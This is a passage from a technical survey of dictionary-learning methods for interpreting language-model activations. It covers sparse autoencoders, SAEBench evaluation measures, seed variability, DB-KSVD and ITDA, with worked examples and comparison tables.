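$$\Delta D = \eta\,R\,\big(Z^\top Z + \varepsilon B I\big)^{-1} Z^\top .$$

The matrix $Z^\top Z$ holds the inner products between the codes of the batch. For 4,096 activations it takes up 67 megabytes, about a thousand times less than $\mathbf{A}$. Solving the system requires about $6 \times 10^{10}$ multiplications, or 5 percent of those the encoder performs on the batch. Picozzi checked that the result agrees with the explicit inverse to within $7 \times 10^{-13}$.

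This shortcut works better with small batches, whereas the methods that build an $m$ by $m$ matrix work better with large ones. With 65,536 activations, $Z^\top Z$ takes 17 gigabytes, and solving the system takes about five times as much computation as running the encoder.

A single batch also gives a poor estimate of $M$ for rare atoms. A feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens appears in about one of every 2,400 batches of 4,096 tokens, and its atom gets no update from the others. The preconditioner makes the update from each appearance larger, because the step no longer shrinks as the batch size grows, but atoms still learn at different speeds.

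It can also fit the batch too closely. If no code in the batch is a linear combination of the others, then with $\eta = 1$ and $\varepsilon$ near zero, the new dictionary would perfectly reconstruct every activation in the batch from its current code, including the noise. The learning rate and $\varepsilon$ have to be set to prevent this.

Picozzi tested the method with TopK SAEs on activations from Pythia-410M, a small open language model. He planted artificial features in the real activations, at half the typical strength of the background, so that he would have known features to look for. He also capped the length of activations at about the 95th percentile, because the longest was about 15 times the median. After training, he paired the learned atoms with the planted features and averaged the absolute cosines. The table shows the averages over three seeds, and the cosine rose in all three.

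| | Ordinary decoder update | Preconditioned update |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine with planted features | 0.167 | 0.480 |
| Variance explained | 0.535 | 0.622 |
| Atoms that fired at least once | 21.8% | 62.3% |

The improvement is large, and the preconditioned SAE also had far fewer dead atoms. But a cosine of 0.48 is far from recovering the planted directions, and these are the strongest figures Picozzi reports for dictionary learning. The ordinary SAE left 78 percent of its atoms unused, while SAEs with the auxiliary loss often leave almost none. The auxiliary loss takes less computation and might provide part of the same gain, so a stricter test would compare it with preconditioning on the same activations. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* introduces BeFOND, a method for learning a dictionary without an encoder that includes a related correction.

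## Comparing dictionaries learned by different methods

Picozzi could score his dictionaries against features he had planted, but nobody knows the true features of a real language model. Reconstruction error, the training objective, can favor the wrong dictionary even when both methods use the same $m$ and $k$, as a small example shows.

Suppose a model stores "mammal" along a direction $f_1$ and "pig" along a perpendicular direction $f_2$, each with strength 1 when present. Every pig is a mammal, so a token about a pig has the activation $f_1 + f_2$, and a token about any other mammal has the activation $f_1$. The true dictionary, $\{f_1, f_2\}$, needs two nonzeros to encode a pig token, while the dictionary $\{f_1, (f_1+f_2)/\sqrt{2}\}$ needs only one. With $k = 1$, the second dictionary reconstructs every activation exactly, while the true one leaves a squared error of 1 on every pig token.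 The second dictionary's codes for pig tokens also have a lower L1 norm, 1.41 against 2. But its mammal atom doesn't fire on pig tokens, so a researcher who used that atom to find text about mammals would miss the text about pigs.

A better optimiser cannot fix this problem, known as feature absorption, because the flawed dictionary has the lower objective value. If a classical method reaches a lower error than an SAE, it may do so partly by absorbing more features. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) describes a more extreme case, in which an infinitely wide SAE with one nonzero per code could reconstruct everything perfectly and still reveal nothing useful about the model.

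Karvonen and colleagues applied SAEBench, a set of eight measures, to more than 200 SAEs of seven types. One type, the Matryoshka SAE, trains nested parts of its dictionary to each reconstruct the activation separately. At 40 to 200 nonzeros per code, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed worse than TopK SAEs but came first on five of the eight measures.

### Measures for real activations

Loss recovered measures how much the reconstruction error harms the language model. A program replaces the activation $x$ with its reconstruction while the model runs, and records the model's loss on predicting the next token, $H^*$. If $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the loss of the unmodified model and $H_0$ is the loss when zeros replace the activation, the score is

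$$\frac{H_0 - H^*}{H_0 - H_{\text{orig}}}.$$

If the model's loss is 2 with its original activations, 12 with zeros in their place and 2.5 with the reconstruction, the loss recovered score is 0.95. This looks nearly perfect even though the reconstruction raises the loss by a quarter, because inserting zeros raises it far more. The score also doesn't measure the quality of individual atoms. Principal component analysis with as many nonzeros as dimensions reconstructs the activations perfectly, so it scores 1 whether or not its atoms are useful.

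Sparse probing tests whether a few atoms capture a known concept, such as whether a text is in French. It averages each atom's coefficient over the tokens of each text, finds the atoms whose averages differ most between French and other texts, and trains a classifier on those atoms alone. A classifier given one atom will be accurate if that atom fires on all French text, but not if French is split among ten atoms by subject. SAEBench uses 35 such tasks from five datasets, so the measure covers only a tiny share of the concepts in a language model.

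The absorption measure looks for the pig problem in spelling. For each letter, the program trains a classifier on raw activations to detect tokens that start with that letter, which gives a direction $p$. It then finds the main atoms for the letter by sparse probing. An atom's contribution to the letter is its coefficient times its inner product with $p$. If the main atoms account for less of the letter than the activation contains, the score for that token is

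$$\frac{\text{contribution of other atoms}}{\text{contribution of other atoms} + \text{contribution of main atoms}}.$$

For the token "snake", a contribution of 1 from a snake atom and 2 from the main S atom gives a score of one third. SAEBench averages the scores over tokens and reports one minus the average, so higher is better. The measure can miss absorption in any hierarchy other than spelling. It can also exaggerate absorption, because SAEBench's default settings count all other atoms with a positive contribution, so small accidental overlaps add to a token's score. This could penalise a dictionary with many similar atoms, such as those that Valentin and colleagues got from K-SVD.

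Automated interpretability works much like the test by O'Neill and colleagues described earlier. A language model reads a description of an atom, such as "percent signs after numbers", and predicts which of 14 new passages activate it. Ten of the passages are random and usually don't activate the atom, so always answering "no" would be right about 71 percent of the time. Scores therefore fall within a narrow range. The test also does not measure whether the model being studied uses the feature.

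To measure spurious correlation removal, the program trains a classifier to tell professors from nurses on text in which every professor is male and every nurse is female, so the classifier learns gender as well as profession. The program then sets the coefficients of the atoms most closely related to gender to zero and tests the classifier on balanced text. If the accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.74, and a classifier trained on profession alone reaches 0.95, the score is $0.14/0.35 = 0.4$. The score depends on how many atoms the program removes, and the test covers only gender in biographies and sentiment in product reviews.

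The attribute disentanglement test uses RAVEL, a dataset of attributes of cities and Nobel laureates. To make the model treat Paris as a Japanese city, the program copies some of the coefficients for "Tokyo" into the code for "Paris", decodes the result and inserts it into the model. The model should then place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. The score averages how often the intended attribute changes correctly and how often the others stay the same. A mask trained on 7,000 examples selects which coefficients to copy, so a group of atoms can produce a good score even if no single atom matches an attribute.

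Two of these measures do not test the atoms themselves. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) demonstrated this with two deliberately broken SAEs. Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench, took a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 atoms and shuffled the atoms so that each coefficient multiplied the wrong one. The second version replaced the weights with random numbers and used a threshold to keep the number of nonzeros the same. The last column gives the smallest difference between two single scores that exceeds the measure's noise, based on five repeated evaluations of a larger Gemma Scope SAE.

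| Measure | Original SAE | Shuffled atoms | Random weights | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five atoms | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, ten atoms | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 | 0.031 |
| Attribute disentanglement | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 | 0.004 |

Shuffling the atoms while keeping the codes fixed ruins the dictionary but doesn't change its sparse probing or interpretability scores, because both use only the codes. A comparison of dictionaries therefore needs at least one measure that uses the atoms.

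### Recovery of known features

*SynthSAEBench* generates its own activations, so the true features are known. According to Chanin's account of the benchmark, these features are 16,384 random directions, some of which fire much more often than others. About two thirds of them belong to trees, in which a feature can fire only if its parent does, just as an animal can be a pig only if it is a mammal. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 atoms, so it cannot represent every feature.

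The benchmark scores the dictionary and the codes separately. For the dictionary, it pairs each atom with a different true feature to maximize the total absolute cosine, then averages the cosines. It calls this average the mean correlation coefficient, a name O'Neill and colleagues used for an average over codes. In the pig example, the flawed dictionary has cosines of 1 and 0.71 with the true directions, so it scores 0.85. For the codes, the benchmark computes an F1 score from how well each atom's firing matches that of its best-correlated feature. If one mammal token in five is about a pig, the flawed mammal atom fires only on mammal tokens but misses 20 percent of them, so its F1 is 0.89. The flaw lowers both scores but does not show up in the reconstruction error.

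The activations in *SynthSAEBench* are exact sums of fixed directions plus a constant, which may not be true of a language model's activations. *SynthSAEBench* describes itself as a lower-bound test because a method that fails under these favourable conditions is unlikely to work on real activations, though one that passes may still fail on them.

Chanin also used the benchmark to check the other measures on 35 SAEs and a perfect dictionary with perfect codes. Sparse probing followed the cosine score fairly well, but with 16 atoms almost every SAE had an accuracy above 0.99 on tasks about single features, while their cosine scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Spurious correlation removal was a much worse measure. With ten atoms removed, 11 of the 35 SAEs scored higher than the perfect dictionary, and with 50 or more removed, better SAEs tended to score lower. Chanin recommends against using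 it, and the results also weaken the part of the case for Matryoshka SAEs that depends on it.

### Variation between seeds

Two runs of the same method can produce quite different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed for the initial weights. They paired the atoms of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder rows and once by decoder columns. They counted an atom as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

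By this definition, two SAEs with 32,768 atoms for Pythia-160M shared 42 percent of their atoms. For Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 atoms shared 30 percent. Across nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35 percent of the atoms in any one appeared in none of the other eight. Many of the unshared atoms had good descriptions, so a single run probably misses interpretable features. The overlap fell as $m$ or $k$ grew and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs.

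A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so the criterion is fairly lenient. The flawed pig atom has a cosine of 0.71 with the true pig direction, so it would still count as a match.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more agreement on GPT-2. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 atoms, and an atom from one SAE reappeared in another about 75 percent of the time on average. Most atoms reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable atoms fired less often, and even removing four times as many of them changed the reconstruction and the model's loss much less than removing stable ones. As a group, though, the unstable atoms occupied much the same lower-dimensional subspace of activation space in every run. An atom may therefore be missing from a second dictionary because that dictionary uses different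 directions within the same subspace.

These figures are the baseline for comparing methods. If a K-SVD dictionary and an SAE for Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent of their atoms, that would not be evidence that the two methods find different features, because two SAEs trained with different seeds share no more. The test has to compare the overlap between methods with the overlap between seeds of the same method.

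Benchmark scores vary between seeds too. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. On several measures, including sparse probing with one atom, a different version scored best with each seed. Chanin could confidently distinguish differences between versions from chance on only seven of 34 scores, four of which measure reconstruction.

### A checklist for a fair comparison

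A fair test of a classical method against an SAE should meet six conditions:

1. Both methods use the same $m$ and the same $k$, or the same average number of nonzeros if it varies. Karvonen and colleagues recommend testing several values between 20 and 200, because many scores depend strongly on sparsity. Attribute disentanglement tends to improve with more nonzeros, which favours whichever method has the denser codes.
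2. The results give training tokens and wall-clock time separately, and name the hardware. SAEBench trained all its SAEs on 500 million tokens, so the wider ones used more computation.
3. The same solver computes the test codes for both dictionaries, or the results state which solver each one used.
4. The SAE baseline is well tuned. Karvonen and colleagues found that initialising the decoder as the encoder's transpose was important for avoiding dead atoms. Picozzi's ordinary SAE, which left most of its atoms unused, was probably a weak baseline.
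5. Each method runs with several seeds, and the difference between methods exceeds the spread within each. For a classical method, the seed should change the initial dictionary.
6. The test covers more than one width. Between 4,000 and 65,000 atoms, absorption grew worse for every type of SAE in SAEBench, but only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, so two methods that tie at 4,000 atoms may differ clearly at 65,000.

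One method can need fewer tokens than another and still take longer to train. At the Gemma Scope speed given earlier, an SAE takes 24 hours to train on 8 billion activations. A classical method that needed 6 million activations but spent 2,000 times as long on each would take about 36 hours.

To show that a method needs less data than SAEs, both also have to be trained on the same number of tokens. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* reports that its encoder-free method matched Gemma Scope SAEs on sparse probing after about 6 million tokens, while those SAEs had used 8 billion. But SAEs may not need billions of tokens for that score. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs trained on 5 million tokens came close to ones trained on 500 million, both on sparse probing and on loss recovered.

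Dictionaries with similar scores can still differ. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, Ghosh and colleagues found that after 5 million training tokens, only 2 percent of atoms closely matched those in the dictionary trained on 500 million. After 50 million tokens, 29 percent did.

Ignoring the third condition can reverse a conclusion. In the synthetic test by Barin-Pacela and colleagues described earlier, replacing the ReLU SAE's encoder with FISTA raised its score from about 0.25 to 0.4. Suppose a classical dictionary scored 0.3 with FISTA. It would score higher than the SAE with its own encoder, and a researcher might conclude that the classical method had learned better atoms. But if both used FISTA, the SAE's dictionary would score higher. The first comparison is still a legitimate test of the complete methods, but only the second isolates the dictionary.

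## Speeding up K-SVD and building dictionaries from data points

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the usual reason for replacing classical dictionary learning with SAEs, which is that computing a code for every activation does not scale to modern language models. Two groups have recently challenged this. Valentin and colleagues rebuilt K-SVD, the best-known classical method, to process millions of activations. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, skip the dictionary update and use activations as atoms. Both can produce a dictionary in minutes, but with far fewer atoms than the widest SAEs.

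### How K-SVD updates one atom

The online method of Mairal and colleagues holds the codes fixed while it improves an atom. K-SVD changes the atom and its coefficients together. To update atom $j$, the program goes through four steps:

1. Find the activations whose codes use atom $j$.
2. Subtract from each of them the contributions of all the other atoms. The remainders form the columns of a matrix $E_j$ with $d$ rows.
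3. Find the unit vector $d_j$ and the list of coefficients $c$ that minimise $\lVert E_j - d_j c^\top \rVert_F^2$, the sum of the squared errors over all entries.
4. Replace the old atom with $d_j$ and its old coefficients with $c$.

The singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way of factoring a matrix, solves step 3 exactly. The new atom is the first left singular vector of $E_j$, and the new coefficients are the first right singular vector times the largest singular value.

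Suppose the atom is $(1, 0)$ and two activations use it, with remainders $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$. The best coefficients for this atom are 3 and 1, which leave a squared error of 10. If the coefficients stay fixed, the best atom of length one is about $(0.86, 0.51)$, and the error falls to 6.7. This atom leans toward the first activation because that activation has the larger coefficient. K-SVD instead finds the atom $(0.71, 0.71)$ with both coefficients equal to 2.83, and the error falls to 4.

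Step 1 preserves sparsity by limiting the SVD to activations that already use atom $j$. If the SVD included all activations, nearly every one would get a nonzero coefficient for that atom. The restriction also means that an update can remove a nonzero from a code but never add one. Aharon and colleagues therefore warn against skipping the coding step, since activations could then never switch to better atoms.

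The updates have to run one after another because each one changes an atom and coefficients that the next atom's remainders depend on. Aharon and colleagues also tried updating all atoms at once from the same codes. That version converged too, but to a worse solution, and it typically needed more than four times as many iterations.

Each update also takes a lot of memory and computation when the dataset is large. In the worked example, an atom appears in about 2.4 million codes on average, so $E_j$ would occupy 22 gigabytes, and one iteration would have to decompose 131,072 such matrices in sequence. Rubinstein and colleagues made K-SVD faster by replacing the exact SVD with a quick approximation. Even so, according to Valentin and colleagues, earlier implementations handled at most hundreds of dimensions and tens of thousands of samples.

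### The changes in DB-KSVD

Valentin and colleagues call their version double-batch K-SVD (DB-KSVD) because it divides both the atoms and the data into batches. Its coding step uses plain matching pursuit with the Gram-matrix shortcut and stops when the next pick would bring the number of distinct atoms above $k$.

For the dictionary update, the program shuffles the atoms and divides them into groups of $w$, the number of available processor threads. Each thread updates one atom using its own copy of the current dictionary and codes. The threads then exchange their results and start on the next group. With 128 threads and 4,096 atoms, a full update takes 32 rounds. Each atom's update doesn't include the changes being made at the same time to 127 other atoms, about 3 percent of the dictionary. In the fully parallel version, it doesn't include the changes to any other atom. The result differs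 from that of sequential K-SVD, but Valentin and colleagues found that convergence was not significantly slower.

The program also avoids computing a full SVD. The first left singular vector of $E_j$ is also the leading eigenvector of $E_jE_j^\top$, a $d$ by $d$ matrix whose size does not depend on the number of activations. For the two remainders above,

$$E_jE_j^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 6 \\ 6 & 10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

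Repeatedly multiplying a vector by this matrix turns it toward the leading eigenvector. The direction moves from the old atom $(1, 0)$ to $(0.86, 0.51)$, then $(0.75, 0.66)$, then $(0.72, 0.70)$, approaching $(0.71, 0.71)$. The Lanczos method, which Valentin and colleagues found to be the fastest, does the same multiplications but combines the intermediate vectors, so it needs fewer steps.

The $d$ by $d$ matrix is useful mainly for very large batches. With $B$ activations in a batch, $E_j$ has about $Bk/m$ columns, which is 320 for $B = 65{,}536$, $m = 4{,}096$ atoms and $k = 20$. This is less than $d = 2{,}304$, so $E_j^\top E_j$ would be smaller on average. The $d$ by $d$ matrix becomes smaller at about 470,000 activations per batch.

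The last change is to process the data in batches, as SAE training does. Each iteration codes one batch and uses it to update the whole dictionary. Valentin and colleagues report that this helps even when all the data fit in memory, because many updates from moderate batches improve the dictionary more in a given time than a few updates from large ones. They recommend batches 10 to 100 times larger than $d$.

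### The cost formula

Valentin and colleagues give the number of operations per iteration as

$$O\big(dm(m + B) + d^2(kB + m)\big).$$

The term with $m^2$ is $dm^2$, the cost of computing the Gram matrix $D^\top D$. The term $dmB$ is the product $D^\top x$ for every activation in the batch, $d^2kB$ is the cost of forming the matrices $E_jE_j^\top$ for all atoms, and $d^2m$ is the cost of finding their leading eigenvectors. Dividing by $dmB$ expresses the total in encoder passes per activation:

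$$\frac{m}{B} + 1 + \frac{dk}{m} + \frac{d}{B}.$$

The table shows these terms for $d = 2{,}304$ and batches of 65,536. The formula omits constant factors, so the totals are rough.

| Atoms and nonzeros | Gram matrix | $D^\top x$ | Forming $E_jE_j^\top$ | Eigenvectors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $m = 4{,}096$, $k = 20$ | 0.06 | 1 | 11.3 | 0.04 | 12.3 |
| $m = 16{,}384$, $k = 20$ | 0.25 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.04 | 4.1 |
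| $m = 131{,}072$, $k = 40$ | 2 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.04 | 3.7 |

For small dictionaries, most of the computation is spent updating atoms, because each atom appears in many codes. In the worked example, the Gram matrix takes the largest share of the computation.

Valentin and colleagues simplify the formula to $O(d^3)$ by assuming $m$ is a fixed multiple of $d$ and $B$ is roughly 10 to 100 times $d$. This hides the dependence on $m$. Their dictionaries have about two and seven atoms per dimension, compared with 57 in the worked example.

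Memory is less of a problem. Their runs took about 80 gigabytes of ordinary RAM, nearly all of it because each of the 128 threads kept its own copy of $E_j$, which takes about 0.6 gigabytes. At 131,072 atoms, the Gram matrix and the inner products would add about 100 gigabytes, which a large server can hold.

### Speed

The main runs used 2.6 million activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, split into 40 batches of 65,536, on a Google Cloud machine with 128 threads and no GPU. The table gives the time for one batch. Valentin and colleagues extrapolated the times for plain K-SVD from smaller problems.

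| Atoms | $k$ | DB-KSVD | Plain K-SVD (estimated) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 20 | 5.5 s | 65,000 s | 12,000 |
| 4,096 | 40 | 10.9 s | 100,000 s | 9,200 |
| 4,096 | 80 | 338 s | 160,000 s | 470 |
| 16,384 | 20 | 17.1 s | 74,000 s | 4,300 |
| 16,384 | 40 | 21.5 s | 130,000 s | 6,000 |
| 16,384 | 80 | 42.0 s | 260,000 s | 6,200 |

For 4,096 atoms and $k = 20$, plain K-SVD would need about 30 days for the 40 batches. Valentin and colleagues say that DB-KSVD takes about 8 minutes. The measured batch times for DB-KSVD add up to only 3.6 minutes, and Valentin and colleagues do not explain the difference.

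The baseline is the original 2006 algorithm, with all processor cores available for its matrix operations. It leaves out the improvements Rubinstein and colleagues published in 2008, so the speed-up over the best earlier software is probably less than 10,000-fold.

The running times do not closely follow the operation count either. Going from 4,096 to 16,384 atoms at $k = 20$ should have taken 1.3 times as long, but it took 3.1 times as long. Doubling $k$ from 40 to 80 with 4,096 atoms should have at most doubled the time, but the time increased by a factor of 31. Valentin and colleagues attribute this to the wider matrices $E_j$, which create a new bottleneck.

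At this batch size, the same run took about twice as long on a machine with 96 processor threads and an NVIDIA T4, a modest GPU. With batches of about a million activations, the GPU version was up to ten times faster than the processor-only version, but it was still slower per activation than the processor-only version was with small batches at $k = 20$.

### Quality compared with SAEs

Valentin and colleagues compared their DB-KSVD dictionaries with published SAEs on the six SAEBench measures described in the previous section. With 4,096 atoms on Gemma 2 2B, DB-KSVD beat the ReLU SAE on every measure except automated interpretability and one of the sparse probing settings. It roughly matched the other SAE types, including the Matryoshka SAE, on every measure except automated interpretability. Results were similar with 16,384 atoms and on Pythia-160M, and with 16,384 atoms on Gemma, DB-KSVD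 had better absorption scores than almost every SAE.

These are good results for a method trained on about 190 times less data than the benchmark's SAEs, which used 500 million tokens. They are weaker evidence that K-SVD needs less data than an SAE, because Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on only 5 million tokens came close to fully trained ones on two of the same measures. Each method also computed its own codes, so the scores compare complete systems, not the dictionaries alone.

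Valentin and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on images. They trained a TopK SAE and a DB-KSVD dictionary, each with 4,096 atoms, on about 1.3 million vectors from two sizes of DINOv2, an image model, and used matching pursuit to compute the test codes for both. The table gives the results for $k = 32$.

| Model | Method | Variance explained | Probing accuracy, one atom | Automated interpretability |
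|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S, $d = 384$ | SAE | 0.812 | 0.915 | 0.723 |
| | DB-KSVD | 0.875 | 0.851 | 0.817 |
| DINOv2-B, $d = 768$ | SAE | 0.794 | 0.932 | 0.797 |
| | DB-KSVD | 0.817 | 0.893 | 0.802 |

K-SVD reconstructed the vectors better than the SAE did, with a larger advantage in the smaller model. The SAE was better at capturing a known image class with a single atom, but this gap nearly closed when the classifier could use five atoms (0.972 against 0.969 on DINOv2-B). So the K-SVD dictionary contained much of the same information but spread it over more atoms.

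Part of the difference may come from the signs of the coefficients. About half of DB-KSVD's coefficients were negative in these tests, against about 5 percent for the SAE dictionary. An atom that takes both signs covers two opposite directions, which would need two atoms if coefficients could only be positive. So 4,096 signed atoms can replace up to 8,192 unsigned ones, which gives K-SVD an advantage in reconstruction even when $m$ and $k$ are the same. Signed coefficients could also hurt interpretability, since an atom may represent one thing when its coefficient is positive and something unrelated when it is negative. Restricting matching pursuit to positive coefficients would test the effect of signs.

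Two such different methods could score alike because they fit the same kind of model to the same kind of data and fall short for the same reasons. Their similar scores therefore don't show that both are close to the theoretical limit, which Valentin and colleagues suggest as a possible explanation. In the synthetic tests of Barin-Pacela and colleagues, the SAEs and the classical learner recovered 5,000 features about equally badly, while a solver given the true dictionary recovered them almost perfectly.

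### Near-duplicate atoms and nested training

The near-duplicate atoms were a problem mainly in the dictionaries with 4,096 atoms, and atoms overlapped more at small $k$. Aharon and colleagues met the same problem in 2006 and recommended replacing one atom of each such pair with the training vector that the dictionary represents worst.

Valentin and colleagues instead borrow the nested structure of Matryoshka SAEs. They divide the 4,096 atoms into groups of 256, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 and give each group an equal share of the nonzeros, so each group gets eight when $k = 40$. They train the first group on the activations, the second on what the first leaves unexplained, and so on. At test time, they compute the codes over the whole dictionary at once.

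The pig example from the previous section shows why this can help. Suppose one mammal token in five is about a pig, so four activations in five are $f_1$ and the fifth is $f_1 + f_2$. With $k = 2$, any two independent atoms in the plane of $f_1$ and $f_2$ reconstruct every activation exactly, so the ordinary objective doesn't favor the true pair. In the nested version with one atom per group, the first atom has to approximate every activation by itself, and K-SVD sets it to about $0.97f_1 + 0.23f_2$. The second atom fits the remainders and comes out as $-0.23f_1 + 0.97f_2$. Each has a cosine of 0.97 with one of the true directions. But the second atom still fires on every token, because it has a coefficient of $-0.23$ on mammals that aren't pigs.

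With 4,096 atoms, nested training greatly reduced the number of near-duplicates. It improved absorption and automated interpretability but slightly lowered loss recovered and spurious correlation removal, as it also does in SAEs. With 16,384 atoms, the ordinary DB-KSVD dictionary already had little overlap between atoms, and nesting no longer improved automated interpretability much. This fits Valentin and colleagues' idea that overlapping atoms are harder to interpret. They could not tell whether the benefit comes from better atoms or from codes that are easier to compute.

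### From millions of activations to billions

One pass through 8 billion activations requires about 122,000 batches. If the time per batch stays the same, the pass would take about 8 days for 4,096 atoms and 24 days for 16,384, at $k = 20$ on the same machine. Scaling up the 8-minute run instead gives about 17 days for 4,096 atoms.

No one seems to have published a DB-KSVD run with more than 16,384 atoms, so the running time for 131,072 atoms has to be estimated from the formula for the operation count. At $k = 20$, the formula gives 6.6 times as many operations as for 16,384 atoms, or roughly 160 days on that machine. The true figure could be higher, since the formula underestimated the increase between the two measured sizes. The machine is also much weaker than the eight TPU chips that would train an SAE of this size in about a day. At this width, DB-KSVD needs as many operations per activation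 as three to four encoder passes, while a simple SAE training step needs as many as five, so most of the gap could close if someone ran the whole method efficiently on accelerators. That would require moving the atom updates off the processors, where they now run one per thread.

In Valentin and colleagues' experiments, reconstruction error levelled off after about 1.3 million activations, for both 4,096 and 16,384 atoms and at every $k$. Training on twice as many activations brought no further gain, which suggests that a much larger run would help little at these dictionary sizes. However, they say in their conclusion that it is unclear whether millions of samples are enough or whether the method has to scale further.

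One reason to doubt that the plateau means the data are exhausted is that the average error can stop falling while many rare features still have no atom, as it can with SAEs.

The other reason is the update rule. DB-KSVD replaces each atom with the singular vector of the current batch and keeps no running sums like the matrices $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{B}$ of the online method. An atom's precision therefore depends on how many activations use it in one batch, however long the stream is. That number averages 320 for 4,096 atoms at $k = 20$ and 80 for 16,384, and would be only 20 in the worked example. An atom for a feature that fires once in 100,000 tokens usually has at most one activation per batch to learn from. When there is one, K-SVD sets the atom to the direction of that single remainder, including its noise, and overwrites it when the feature next appears. To give such a feature 320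 examples at a time, a batch would need 32 million activations, which take up about 300 gigabytes. The error may therefore have levelled off at a limit set by the batch size, and a method that averages over batches might continue to improve. Valentin and colleagues did not test this.

The lower bound of Jung and colleagues also implies that the number of recoverable atoms grows with the square root of the number of samples. The Stanford AI Lab's blog post about DB-KSVD mistakenly says that it grows with the square.

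### ITDA: activations as atoms

Leask and colleagues build a dictionary without any optimisation. ITDA starts with a small set of common activations as its first atoms, then takes new activations in batches and does the following for each:

1. Compute a code with $k$ nonzeros by matching pursuit on the current dictionary.
2. Measure the squared error of the reconstruction.
3. If the error is above a threshold $\tau$, scale the activation to length one and add it to the dictionary.

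Activations in the same batch can be nearly identical, so the program removes duplicate atoms afterwards. The researcher chooses the threshold $\tau$ instead of the number of atoms, and a lower $\tau$ gives a larger dictionary with a smaller error.

ITDA never changes an atom once it is in the dictionary, so it could use the Gram-matrix shortcut without its main drawback, having to recompute the matrix for every batch as DB-KSVD does. Each new atom would only add one row and one column. Building the whole matrix for 131,072 atoms would take about $2 \times 10^{13}$ multiplications, less than a second at the speed assumed earlier. The published algorithm doesn't use the shortcut and recomputes all inner products at each step, which is practical because it processes so few activations. Without the shortcut, coding a million activations with 131,072 atoms and $k = 40$ would take about two minutes.

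Leask and colleagues report that ITDA reached its best performance after 1.2 million tokens, compared with hundreds of millions for the SAEs they tested. They describe ITDA as 100 times faster to train, but their timings on GPT-2 small give a factor of 15 to 60. An ITDA dictionary took 8 minutes on average, and an SAE took two to eight hours on similar hardware.

For very large models, the greatest saving comes from running the language model less to collect activations. Leask and colleagues built dictionaries for the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 from a million activations each, using a consumer GPU to build the dictionaries. At the time, open SAEs existed only for models of up to 27 billion parameters. Leask and colleagues lacked the resources to run SAEBench on models that large, so the evidence for these dictionaries consists mainly of examples. They describe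 three of the 17,939 atoms for the 70-billion-parameter model, which they say they hand-picked. One responds to the word "How", another to expressions of surprise, and the third to offers of help, particularly with homework.

On smaller models, where the researchers could measure quality, the results were mixed. ITDA generally reconstructed activations better than ReLU SAEs but worse than TopK SAEs on two Pythia models, and it did substantially worse than the available SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. Leask and colleagues left out two SAEBench measures that rely on assumptions about SAE decoders, and they advise caution with the interpretability scores.

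### Why data points make imperfect atoms

An activation usually contains many features at once, and an atom copied from it contains all of them. In the pig example, ITDA with $k = 1$ and a threshold below 1 adds $f_1$ when it first processes another mammal. The first pig token then has a squared error of 1, so ITDA adds $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$. The result is the flawed dictionary from the previous section, in which the mammal atom doesn't fire on pigs. A larger $k$ wouldn't fix this. ITDA still couldn't add $f_2$ as an atom, because no activation points along $f_2$ alone. The mixing is worse in a real model. An activation made of 40 perpendicular features of equal strength has a cosine of only 0.16 with each.

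One published example decomposes the activation at the word "information" in a patent text about a camera system. The largest coefficient belongs to an activation from a text about electronic imaging for financial documents, the next two to activations from other technical texts, and the fifth to one from a text about someone gathering information about labour during pregnancy. Together, these atoms seem to capture the subject, the style and the word, but no single atom isolates any of them.

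Leask and colleagues treat the text and token each atom was copied from as a built-in label. This label can mislead, as it did for the homework atom, which came from the word "a" in an advertisement for homework help. The label doesn't show whether the atom stands for the word or its context. ITDA's codes can also contain negative coefficients, though large ones are extremely rare.

ITDA has an advantage over K-SVD and SAEs on rare features because a single appearance is enough to create an atom, if it raises the error above the threshold. But ITDA never averages over later appearances, so the atom keeps the noise and unrelated features of that one token. The threshold applies to the absolute squared error, so ITDA is also more likely to add atoms from activations with unusually large norms.

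The order of the data matters too, because an activation added to the dictionary early can make later ones unnecessary. Leask and colleagues suspect that better ordering could be very important for the method, but no published follow-up seems to have tested this.

The labels do make ITDA useful for comparing models. Two ITDA dictionaries built from the same text can contain the same tokens even if they come from different models, whereas SAEs trained on different models have no atoms in common by construction. Leask and colleagues measured the overlap between two ITDA dictionaries as the number of tokens in both divided by the number in at least one. The overlap was 0.56 to 0.59 for two GPT-2 models of the same size trained from different random starting points, and 0.46 to 0.47 for models of different sizes. Using this measure, they matched corresponding layers in separately trained GPT-2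 models with 88 to 89 percent accuracy, better than with the established methods they tested.

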